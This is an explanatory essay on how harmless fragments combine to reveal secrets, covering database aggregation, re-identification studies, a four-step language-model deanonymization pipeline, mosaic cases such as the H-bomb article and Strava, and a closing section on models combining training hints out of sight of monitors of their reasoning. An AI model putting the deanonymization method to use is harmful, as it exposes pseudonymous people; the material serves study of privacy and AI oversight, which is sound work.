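If someone learns that *A* is 0, only the first two rows remain possible, and *S* is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The chance that *S* is 1 is still a half, as it was before. The same is true if they learn that *A* is 1, or if they learn only *B*. Each bit alone therefore gives no information about the secret, but the two together reveal it completely. Cryptographers use this construction to split a key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

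The danger of releasing either bit depends entirely on whether the other is already public, because one bit alone discloses nothing and the two together disclose everything.

Facts about the world are rarely as clean as coin tosses, but some secrets lie almost wholly in how the pieces fit together. Lunt (1990), summarizing an earlier workshop in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, gives the example of the number 17.3. Nobody would classify the number alone, but the fact that it is the yield of a particular weapon may be secret. Order can matter in the same way. Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin, writing in the volume edited by Burns, imagine a sentence saying that a weapon's secrets are hidden in a painting on a certain wall of a certain building. Each word is harmless, and an alphabetical list of the words is more or less harmless too. Likewise, a list of employees and a list of salaries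 are safe to publish separately unless both are in the same order.

### The agency phone book

Military databases also raised the question of whether the number of items in a collection could make it secret. In the standard example, an intelligence agency will give callers the phone number of any employee they ask about, but it classifies the complete phone book. A user may see any *k* of the book's *n* entries, but no more. Lunt (1989), in *Aggregation and Inference*, distinguished this kind of rule from the problem of inference. She called it "quantity-based aggregation," according to Al Khalil, Gabillon and Capolsini (2017), in *A Comprehensive View on Quantity Based Aggregation for Cadastral Databases*.

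The same phone book also illustrates inference. Al Khalil and colleagues suppose that names and numbers are unclassified, that each employee's department is confidential, and that all the numbers in a department end in the same digits. A caller who gets two numbers with the same ending learns that those two people work together. A limit of, say, fifty entries would not prevent this, because two are enough, but it would stop a caller from getting a fifty-first number even if they could infer nothing from it.

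Victoria Ashby of MITRE, a research contractor, found real limits of this kind in military classification guides. In some army systems, up to five records were unclassified and more than five were secret. Some researchers who heard her report objected that this protected the wrong thing. They thought the secret was whatever someone could infer from the records, not the set of six itself. It's hard to see what a sixth record could reveal that a fifth could not, and two people with five records each can pool them.

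In *NCSC Technical Report*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues ask what the agency with the phone book is trying to hide. It might be the total number of staff, the size of each division, or the names of people with special skills. An outsider would need most of the book, or a good estimate of its length, to work out the total, but only a single entry with a job title to identify the one employee who speaks a rare language.

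One of the report's clearer examples is a communications network. News that one circuit has failed is not sensitive, but a list of all the current failures is. If three circuits connect two bases, an adversary who learns that two are down knows that cutting the third will isolate the bases from each other. The example of an army's list of units is less clear. The full list is classified, though the details of each unit are not, probably because it would reveal the army's capacity to fight. But an adversary might estimate that capacity from the combat units alone, or from the communications units that support them. Ashby and colleagues report that it was difficult to get anyone to decide how many units could safely appear together.

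Officials kept such rules because the alternatives were worse. An agency that keeps every phone number secret can't easily do business with outsiders. Still, some researchers considered the rules fundamentally unsound. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) accepted that a large release can be risky where a small one is not, but argued that the owner of a database should be able to specify which secrets need protection. That seems right, because a numerical limit is a substitute for knowing what the collection would reveal, and it will be too strict or too loose unless someone works that out.

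### Why checking each release separately fails

A reviewer who judges releases one at a time will miss every combination described above. The payroll total of $252,500 discloses a salary only if the previous month's total was also released, and the reviewer can't tell that from the page. In Denning's example, both questions about the women's pay complied with the rule on group size, and answering either one alone would have been safe.

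The two coin tosses show that a reviewer who checks each piece separately cannot solve the problem by being more careful. On its own, *A* looks the same as random bits that have nothing to do with any secret. If the reviewer approves random bits, both *A* and *B* will get through. The only stricter policy is to block all random bits, nearly all of which are harmless.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, described the threat as a series of questions put to a database. Fluitt and colleagues raise the same issue about official statistics. They ask whether someone could use Census Bureau publications to piece together confidential data on almost everyone in the United States, even if the bureau followed its own rules.

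A reviewer therefore needs to know what has already been released. In the Burns volume, Sushil Jajodia of George Mason University describes one way to do this, by recording every question a user asks and checking each new answer against all the earlier ones. He thought this might deter some snoopers, but could be too cumbersome to use and would catch only a limited range of inferences. It doesn't help against two users who share their answers, or against one who already knows something from elsewhere. Jajodia considered this last problem the biggest, because nobody can determine exactly what a user knows. Many researchers assumed that every relevant fact was in the database, which made the mathematics manageable but ignored outside knowledge, such as a colleague's memory of when somebody was hired.

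Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Suppose all flights to Baghdad are top secret, and a clerk without clearance finds that the database rejects Baghdad as a destination but accepts other cities. The clerk has learned that flights to Baghdad are secret, which may itself be sensitive.

### Why most combinations reveal nothing

Most facts reveal nothing more when combined. Twelve names and twelve different salaries, each listed in random order, can be paired in 479,001,600 ways, and nothing in either list favours one pairing over another. Adding a third list, of twelve car registration numbers, makes the matching harder unless it shares some detail with one of the other lists.

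Even facts that share a detail may not combine to reveal a secret. If the snooper in Denning's example knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department, two people fit that description. The snooper can learn from the database that one of them earns $15,000, but not which one, so Dodd's salary remains secret. In Jajodia's military example, the amount of fuel an aircraft needs is a clue to its destination, but so many destinations need the same amount that the clue poses no serious threat. Adding the aircraft's range might not help much, since fuel and range both limit how far it can fly and would rule out many of the same airports.

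Someone can also have the right pieces without knowing which they are. Suppose that *A* and *B* are hidden among a thousand random bits. Only one of the 499,500 possible pairs is the right one. The others also produce a 0 or a 1, and about half of them match the secret by chance. Someone who has all thousand bits but doesn't know which two to combine is still missing a piece of information, and has learned next to nothing about the secret. No amount of computing will change that, because a wrong pair looks just like the right one.

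Searching is easier when the searcher can recognise a correct combination, such as a matched record that fits everything else they know about a person. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel wanted software that would find such combinations before a snooper did. They distinguished three kinds of inference. Some follow strictly from the data, like the payroll subtraction. Others need an extra assumption, like knowing a colleague's start date, and others only make a secret more probable, like the list of airports. Their program would score the difficulty of each step of reasoning and each assumption, and a database owner could treat a secret as safe if every route to it was difficult enough. But someone has to set those scores by guessing what users know, and a start date that a stranger would find hard to discover may be familiar to everyone in the same office.

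## How easily can scattered data identify and expose a person?

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how many details it takes to single out a person in records without names. Their most quoted result is that birth date, sex and postcode together single out 87% of Americans.

### Birth date, sex and postcode

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that 87% of people in the 1990 US census, or 216 million of 248 million, were probably the only ones with their combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode). With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%. Many states were giving or selling researchers and companies hospital records that contained such details.

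Sweeney compared the number of people in each age group in each ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, because she didn't have a list of everyone's birth date. For people aged 19 to 24, for example, there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 possible combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents of that age, she counted them all as probably unique; otherwise, she counted none of them.

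That rule inflates the 87% figure. In a ZIP code with exactly 4,380 such residents, each has only about a 37% chance of having a unique combination, yet Sweeney would have counted them all as unique. She undercounted in ZIP codes just above the limit, but far more people lived in ZIP codes below it.

Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center repeated the exercise with finer data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006). He had counts by sex for each year of age, and he assumed that births fall evenly across the year. By his estimate, 63% of Americans were unique in 2000 and 61% in 1990. He couldn't explain the gap between his figures and Sweeney's because he lacked the details of her method, but her counting rule must account for part of it. The share of people who were unique fell to 4.2% when he used only the month and year of birth, and to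 0.2% when he used only the year.

Both estimates describe people who would be unique in a complete list of the population, but naming them still requires matching their data to a list that includes names. Sweeney later tried this on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their genetic and health information online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier on Security, 2013) reports that 579 of the 1,130 volunteers she reviewed gave their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that she named 241 of those (42%) using voter rolls and other public records. The project checked the names and confirmed 97% of them, counting nicknames as correct, which makes this better evidence than either census estimate. The 42% success rate was lower than both estimates, but still high enough to concern anyone who had posted a medical history.

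### The governor's hospital record

Sweeney's most famous identification came earlier, when she was a graduate student at MIT. In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. The state's Group Insurance Commission was giving researchers hospital records with the names removed. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. According to the usual account, six people on it shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. She found his record and sent it to his office. Federal officials later cited her Cambridge research when they wrote privacy rules for health data.

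Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thought the Weld case proved much less than people believed. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), he pointed out that newspapers had reported Weld's hospital, tests, discharge the next day and influenza diagnosis, which were enough to find his record without a voter list. Weld was also almost certain to be in the data, because he was a state employee known to have been in hospital. An intruder who picked a Cambridge resident at random wouldn't know whether that person was in the data.

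Barth-Jones also objected that the voter list covered only 55% of the city's residents, so somebody missing from it might have shared Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code. About 174 men aged 50 lived in that ZIP code, and Barth-Jones calculated a 62% chance that no other man among them had Weld's birthday. He concluded that the match had roughly a 35% chance of being wrong.

That seems too harsh. The voter list had already ruled out the other registered men, so only unregistered men could have caused a mistake. By Barth-Jones's own estimate, about 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list, which leaves about 61 men. The chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 85%. His point about the newspapers is much stronger and doesn't depend on this calculation.

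Barth-Jones also argued that the privacy rules, in force since 2003, had closed the gap. Under their standard method, a hospital can release only the year of a patient's birth and, in most areas, the first three digits of the ZIP code. In 2011 a team working for the US health department used an expensive commercial database to try to identify patients in about 15,000 records prepared this way. The hospitals confirmed two matches. Citing a 2011 review of attacks by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, Barth-Jones wrote that there were very few cases, if any, of verified re-identification harming someone. These findings are reassuring about hospital records prepared under the rules, but less so about attacks in general, since a blackmailer or an employer who succeeds has no reason to publish the result.

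Sweeney said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that any unique combination of details, demographic or not, can link a nameless dataset to one with names if it appears in both.

### Films and phone masts

The best-known example of this began in October 2006, when Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a prize for improving its recommendations. The data had only ratings and dates, not names. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify themselves in the data.

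*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a program that compares a few facts about a subscriber with every record in the data. It gives extra weight to films that few people have rated and allows for errors in the facts. It reports a match only when the best record scores well ahead of the second best. The program could single out 99% of records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68%. A few ratings are enough because each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the films, and hardly any two subscribers have rated the same ones.

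For these tests, the researchers took the ratings from the Netflix records. A real attacker has to find them somewhere else, such as in a conversation at work or on a public website. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, where people often post reviews under their own names, and found two of them in the Netflix data. One record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate and the other was 15 ahead, while the gap for almost every other user was no more than 2. They could not confirm the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidences. They called the experiment a proof of concept because such a small sample can't show what share of subscribers was exposed.

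Even when an identification is nearly certain, the conclusions someone draws from it can be doubtful. The researchers now had the films that one of the two users had rated privately, and they inferred his politics from his strong opinion of *Fahrenheit 9/11*. They also guessed at his religion from his ratings of two films about Jesus, and suggested that his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, might imply something about his size.

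Location records are about as distinctive as film ratings. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues reported that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Such studies pick a few points from one person's record and count how many other people's records also contain them. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* applies this method to a million people over three months, using the hour and the antenna each phone connected to. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. The rate varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports only about 75% for four points in the Chinese city of Shenzhen.

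A record is unique if no other record contains the same four points, but that alone doesn't reveal whose it is. People often misread these percentages as rates of identification. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for instance, describes the 2013 result as a way to identify users "with an accuracy of 95%." To identify someone, an attacker must also know where that person was at four moments. A spouse or colleague may know this without trying, whereas a stranger would need something like a directory of home and work addresses. The same article reports that such addresses, combined with the two antennas each phone used most, could identify up to 35% of the users of one network.

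### When the data are incomplete

Barth-Jones's doubt about the Cambridge voter list applies to nearly every dataset. If a dataset covers only some of the population, the one record that matches a person may belong to somebody else. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical health insurer that publishes nameless records for 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record with the birth date, sex, ZIP code and diagnosis of a male employee, and it describes a failed cancer treatment. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its other 99,000 customers.

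Rocher and colleagues calculate how likely that is. Once they know how common a combination is, they can calculate the chance that nobody else has it, as in the earlier example of 10,000 residents. Most long combinations are too rare to count in a sample, so they built a statistical model to estimate how common each one is. The model learns from the sample how common each value is and which values tend to go together. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, where they could look up the right answer. When the model gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about one time in fifteen.

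For Weld, it gave a 58% chance that he was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. The second figure is higher because someone who has to choose between two candidates will still be right half the time. Like Barth-Jones's calculation, it gives no credit for the registered voters whom Sweeney had already excluded. If the hospital records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With fifteen demographic details, the model makes 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. (The paper's abstract applies this figure to all Americans.)

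This is a good answer to the insurer, because publishing only a sample gives little protection when the records are detailed. But the 99.98% figure assumes that the attacker knows all fifteen details and that both sources record them the same way. If each detail has a 95% chance of agreeing, all fifteen agree only 46% of the time. A program like Narayanan and Shmatikov's can allow for some errors, but it also accepts more false candidates.

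Rocher and colleagues note that in 2016 journalists identified politicians in a supposedly anonymous set of three million Germans' browsing histories, and learned about their medical conditions and sexual preferences. Data brokers also trade in very detailed records. Experian sold access to a dataset without people's names that held 248 details on each household and covered 120 million Americans.

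### Language models and pseudonymous accounts

All of these attacks need data in tables. Someone who writes on a forum under a pseudonym may mention a home city, an old employer and a hobby in posts years apart, and until recently a person had to read the posts to connect them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that large language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues used a team of AI agents to extract personal traits from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy, but people still had to search LinkedIn for the account holders.

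In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account names, but left in details such as employers, universities and hobbies. An AI agent then searched the web for each person. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the answers it gave were right, a measure called precision. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours.

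For larger tests the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed procedure:

1. A model reduces each account's posts to a short description of the person.
2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar people end up close together, and finds the nearest candidates, usually 100 of them.
3. A model reads the shortlist and picks the best match or none. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
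4. The program scores or ranks the matches by confidence, so that an attacker can keep only the surest.

In one test, researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the full procedure found 45% of these people, while similarity search alone found 4.4% and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

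| Test by Lermen and colleagues | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit, searching the web | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers, searching the web | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists, searching the web | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
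| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |

Most of these tests were easier than a real attack. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't hiding, and they probably write more freely about their work than people who are. Lermen and colleagues say that the edited Hacker News profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts." In the last two tests, they split each person's Reddit history in half and had the program match the halves, which are likely to be more alike than two accounts that somebody has deliberately kept apart. The film test included only people who had mentioned at least one film in both halves. Even so, the program found few of them unless the two halves had many films in common. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people with one film in common and 48% for those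 with ten or more.

The interviews come closest to a real attack. Anthropic had published transcripts of 125 scientists talking about how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. The agent worked on the 33 who had discussed their past research and seems to have identified nine of them, or 7% of all 125. Nobody could confirm those nine, and two further answers contradicted the transcripts. But Anthropic had tried to protect these scientists' identities, and some of them had probably made themselves identifiable by describing a project they had also published.

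People are harder to identify from some documents than from others. Lermen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Alex Nyffenegger and others in which the best models of the time identified many people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Lermen and colleagues' own experiments used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2, so current models probably do better than those did.

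They accept that recall may be lower for people who are trying to stay hidden, but argue that an answer would still probably be right because the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same. This doesn't follow. Suppose the agent had correctly named only a tenth of the 338 Hacker News users and made the same 25 mistakes. With 34 right names and 25 wrong ones, its precision would have fallen from 90% to 58%. An attacker could demand more confidence before accepting an answer, but would then identify even fewer people.

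### One target or a whole population

These percentages don't reflect the advantages of someone who wants to expose a particular person. A jealous ex-partner already knows the target's age, job and habits, may know which forums to search, and can recognise a story that a stranger wouldn't. Narrowing the search to five plausible accounts is almost as useful as finding the right one, because the ex-partner can read all five. Barth-Jones's objection to the Weld case, that the identification relied mostly on newspaper coverage, is a reason to worry about anyone whose life is partly public or whose acquaintances are curious.

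A method that identifies only 45% of the LinkedIn users would often fail someone looking for a particular person, but a fraudster who wants to identify people in bulk could use whichever ones it finds. Identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows, though slowly. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues' recall fell from 68% with 1,000 Hacker News accounts to 55% with 89,000, and they project about 45% with a million. Other kinds of data are less revealing. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* describes an attempt to match photographs to genomes by predicting traits from the faces. The average risk of re-identification was low, and would have been fairly low even with perfect predictions.

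A bigger difficulty in searching a whole population is that most people in it may have no match. In the main experiments, every person sought had a match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one in 10,000 did, the program could still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require it to give a wrong name for no more than about one in a million people without a match. They had tested it on only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the program would still have had about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in the test, but it would give about 55 wrong names for every right one if only one in 10,000 people had a match.

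## Have public fragments revealed state or technical secrets?

People usually identify an anonymous record by matching it to an entry in another list. A state secret, such as how a weapon works, isn't in any public list, so an outsider has to reconstruct it. People have done this several times, but not always by assembling a mosaic of harmless facts. Sometimes they relied mainly on one or two revealing facts, or on their own skill. The difference matters for secrecy because a careful reviewer can spot a revealing fact without any theory of mosaics, and withholding trivial facts won't stop an expert who doesn't need them.

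### Two official tests

The FBI tested the mosaic argument in the late 1970s or early 1980s by searching records it had already released under FOIA for damaging combinations. William Webster, then the bureau's director, described the test, called Operation Mosaic, in a 1982 article. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), Webster wrote that seemingly innocuous information could be combined with records released at another time, or with something the requester already knew. He thought the problem was perhaps greatest in cases of organised crime and foreign espionage.

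In the passage quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2018), Webster said only that such combinations "could reveal clues" to the identity of a source or the extent of an investigation. He didn't say that anyone in the test had identified an informant. In *Operation Mosaic*, Gradecki (2016) asked the FBI for its files on the test, noting that the bureau had never published any details or results. The FBI replied that it had no relevant documents.

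Without those details, nobody outside the bureau can tell how many records the testers used, how often they failed or what they knew beforehand. Agents who already know an informant's name will notice hints that a stranger would miss. A better test would give the released papers to outsiders and count their right and wrong guesses. The requester's own knowledge, which Webster mentioned, also complicates the result. A gang member who remembers that only four people attended a meeting may need just one record to work out who talked.

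Ryan Shapiro, a historian of national security, suspects that the FBI wanted the test to justify limits on FOIA, which Congress had strengthened in 1974. He sued for the files. An FBI worksheet had listed 28 files as relevant or possibly relevant, but the bureau later said they were either irrelevant or legally destroyed. The D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate and sent the case back to the lower court. It also wanted to know why the FBI had dismissed three files that contained the words "Operation Mosaic" and dealt with espionage and organised crime, the two fields Webster had singled out. The public evidence shows that the FBI believed in the danger, but gives little indication of how large it was.

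An earlier test is better documented. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only open literature. A third joined them the next year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published newly declassified papers on the experiment, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because they might have guessed from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

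The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. One of them, David Dobson, later recalled being told that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang." Two reviewers at the time had reservations. Censors have removed much of their critique, but according to the Nuclear Museum, the reviewers seem to have disagreed with the physicists' calculations and estimate of the explosion's size.

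The experiment is strong evidence that skilled people could get most of the way to a secret using open sources. It is weaker evidence for the mosaic argument, because the physicists were reading technical literature on nuclear physics and explosives, not harmless scraps. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, didn't think that just any three physicists could have succeeded. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project scientists had not known, and censorship could not make that fact secret again after 1945.

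A few revealing items may also have helped the physicists, who listed "possible security leaks" they had found at the laboratory and in print. The details remain secret. A country with a complete design would still have been far from having a weapon. The report estimated that plants to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff.

### The hydrogen bomb article

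Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, had much less training than the Livermore physicists. In 1979 he wrote an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources and, according to the Christian Science Monitor, interviewed scientists who didn't suspect what he was after. Time's *Explosion over data in "The H-Bomb Secret"* adds that he had toured federal nuclear facilities with the government's cooperation.

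The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that it could censor even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated," the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), but his reasoning went beyond the mosaic argument. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, had sworn to much the same. The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find all of the article's information in public sources.

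Warren also gave part of the credit to Morland's skill in recognising relevant information and making the right guesses. He compared Morland to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a single photograph in Life magazine. This comparison doesn't obviously help the government's case, because the countries it worried about also had physicists.

Warren answered that the article could save them time. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though only one with a large industrial base could build the weapon. To show how long experts can miss a simple idea, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked part of how a chain reaction works, an error no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. This is the best version of the government's case. Even if every fact was already public, Morland could have supplied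 missing information by picking out the right few from a great many, and that selection would have mattered more than any single fact.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own account of the bomb, and the government abandoned the case. The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

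Officials suspected that scientists had leaked secrets. A press report in the CIA's files, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, quotes a man who replied that writers who repeated Morland's mistakes could have used the same public materials. Shared mistakes do point to a common source, but they don't show whether it was a library or an informant. Hansen also started with more to go on than Morland had, because the lawsuit had made it public that a writer with no secret documents had come close enough to the secret to alarm the government. The government's lawyers also admitted that some of their sealed filings were more sensitive than the article they wanted to suppress.

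Knowledge of the bomb has since spread much further than the bomb itself. The historian Wellerstein observes that children's schoolbooks now include outlines of how it works.

### Maps and photographs

Sean Gorman's doctoral dissertation at George Mason University in Virginia came much closer to a true mosaic. It mapped American businesses and industries together with the fibre-optic cables that connect them. His professor had called the work "tedious and unimportant," Blumenfeld (2003) reported in The Washington Post, but after September 11 companies wanted to seize it and officials wanted to suppress it. Richard Clarke, who had recently left as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman and his professor should burn the dissertation once Gorman had his grade (quoted in beSpacific, *Dissertation Raises Post 9/11 Security Concerns*).

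Gorman took all his data from public websites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*. A single cable route reveals little about the national network. Only someone with many routes can see that several supposedly separate connections run through the same place and would fail together. George Mason University's *On the Map* says that his ability to identify such possible breakdowns caused the concern. He needed some expertise in networks, but he could not have identified them without a large number of dull facts.

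Companies that recognised their own cables had reason to worry, but the alarm does not show how accurate the map was. An old or incomplete map could have shown a weak point where an unlisted cable provided a backup. An attacker would also have had to know what damage a cut would cause. Experts disagreed at the time about whether the dissertation was dangerous.

Strava, the exercise app that later exposed the Swedish prime minister's movements, published a world map of its users' activities in November 2017. The map also depended on a large amount of data, but Strava combined the data itself. It showed more than a billion activities as glowing lines and left out names and individual workouts. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that the map showed foreign soldiers' exercise routes in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. In a city those routes would have been hidden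 among everyone else's, but almost nobody else used the app around a desert base, so a few regular runners were enough to reveal its perimeter.

Removing names protected individual runners but not the bases, because the runners' combined routes revealed them. Ruser needed little technical skill, but he had to think of looking for soldiers and know enough about the war to tell a base from an aid workers' compound. Where a base's location was already public, as many were, the map mainly added signs of which parts people used and which roads they travelled, which a satellite photograph might not show. The Pentagon took this seriously enough to ban deployed personnel from using location features on their devices that August.

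One or two details accounted for nearly all of what photographs of Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, revealed. In 2008 the office of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad published pictures of his visit there, and a computer screen in one of them showed how the plant's centrifuges were grouped. Two years later, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial equipment. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, found a matching arrangement in the worm's code, which was strong evidence that Natanz was the target.

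Most people who saw the photograph could not have understood the screen, so making the match took Langner's expertise. But a knowledgeable Iranian reviewer could have seen the problem from that picture alone. The match also exposed the attackers' secret at least as much as Iran's. Whoever wrote the worm already knew the plant's layout and a great deal about its control equipment that no publicity photograph would show. Nothing in the match suggests that they learned this from the pictures, and they probably had a more direct source.

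### RAND's review of federal data

These cases became well known because somebody succeeded, or seemed to, so they don't show how often public data would help an attacker. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) at the RAND Corporation studied this question in *Mapping the Risks*, written for the government's mapping and imagery agency after federal offices had begun removing maps and other geographical data from their websites. They searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives at 30 agencies that published such data. From these they chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about places such as power stations, dams and ports.

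At first glance, 493 of the 629 datasets (78%) seemed to contain relevant information. The team's targeting specialists then considered what an attacker would need. They thought that 36 datasets (5.7%) could be useful, but that none was critical, meaning that no attack depended on having it. The researchers then looked for the same information on the ground and in sources such as phone books, company websites and trade journals. A scuba enthusiast's website, for example, described the currents around a Californian oil platform. Only four datasets (0.6%) were both potentially useful and hard to replace.

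All four had gone offline or behind a password by then, and the team couldn't examine two of them directly. Agencies had also withdrawn 35 other datasets that the team judged would have given an attacker little or nothing that was hard to find elsewhere. The fall from 78% to under 1% suggests that whether a record mentions something important is a poor test of whether it would help an attacker. An attacker can often learn more by visiting the site, and can switch to another target if information is missing.

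But RAND's count is weak evidence about mosaics, since the team rated each dataset separately. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* expressly leaves out sensitive information that someone might create by integrating data from different sources, and accepts that an attacker could gain more from pieces together than each seems to offer alone. The team also made an exception for data that reveal hidden weak points, such as a choke point in a telecommunications network. Gorman designed his map to find such points, so his work doesn't contradict RAND's figures.

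Of the 36 useful datasets, 13 were analytical tools, many of which combined different kinds of information. One federal website, for example, let users view population figures alongside records of toxic chemicals. Such tools could help an attacker compare targets. RAND thought that people could reproduce most of them with simple analysis of other sources, so removing a tool would usually make an attacker do more work but would not keep the information from them.

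### Facts removed from an AI model's training data

AI developers face a similar problem when they try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model. They can delete every document that states a hazardous fact, but hints may remain in thousands of others. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints during training even if the hints never appeared together.

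In their best-known experiment, they gave five famous cities meaningless labels and trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions from them to other cities. One document might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km, which leaves a ring of possible places. A second distance usually narrows the choice to two points, and a third leaves only one. No single document identified the city as Paris. The researchers excluded reference cities within 2,000 km, so that the model couldn't simply name a neighbour, and added small errors to the distances. After training on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the model could often identify which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

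Another of their tasks resembles the two coin tosses whose results reveal a secret only in combination. The models were trained on whether sums of hidden bits were odd or even. If three bits add up to an odd number, any one of them could still be 0 or 1, yet the models recovered individual bits more often than the researchers' baseline for guessing. GPT-3.5 did worse at these tasks when it was given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and had to answer without written reasoning than when it was trained on them. That suggests it had combined the hints during training, where a person monitoring its written reasoning would not see it happen.

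The models performed unreliably. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples, although GPT-4 outperformed it on every task where the researchers compared them. Another paper from the same month, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), argued that models had trouble deriving new knowledge from separate facts in their training data. All of these models are now far behind the best, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

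The Paris experiment also differs from censorship because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to attach a new label to it. A model never trained on descriptions of a dangerous procedure would have to work out the procedure itself. The hints were also unusually concentrated, because the researchers trained the model only on distances and directions during that stage. In ordinary training data, a few relevant sentences might lie among billions of unrelated ones.

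In later experiments, models drew broader conclusions from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several from 2025. A model trained to write insecure code could describe its code as insecure without having been told that it was. Another, trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds, began to behave in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later data. These findings make it less safe to assume that a model learns only what its documents state. But they concern a model's habits or facts it was given, and recovering a deleted technical procedure is harder.

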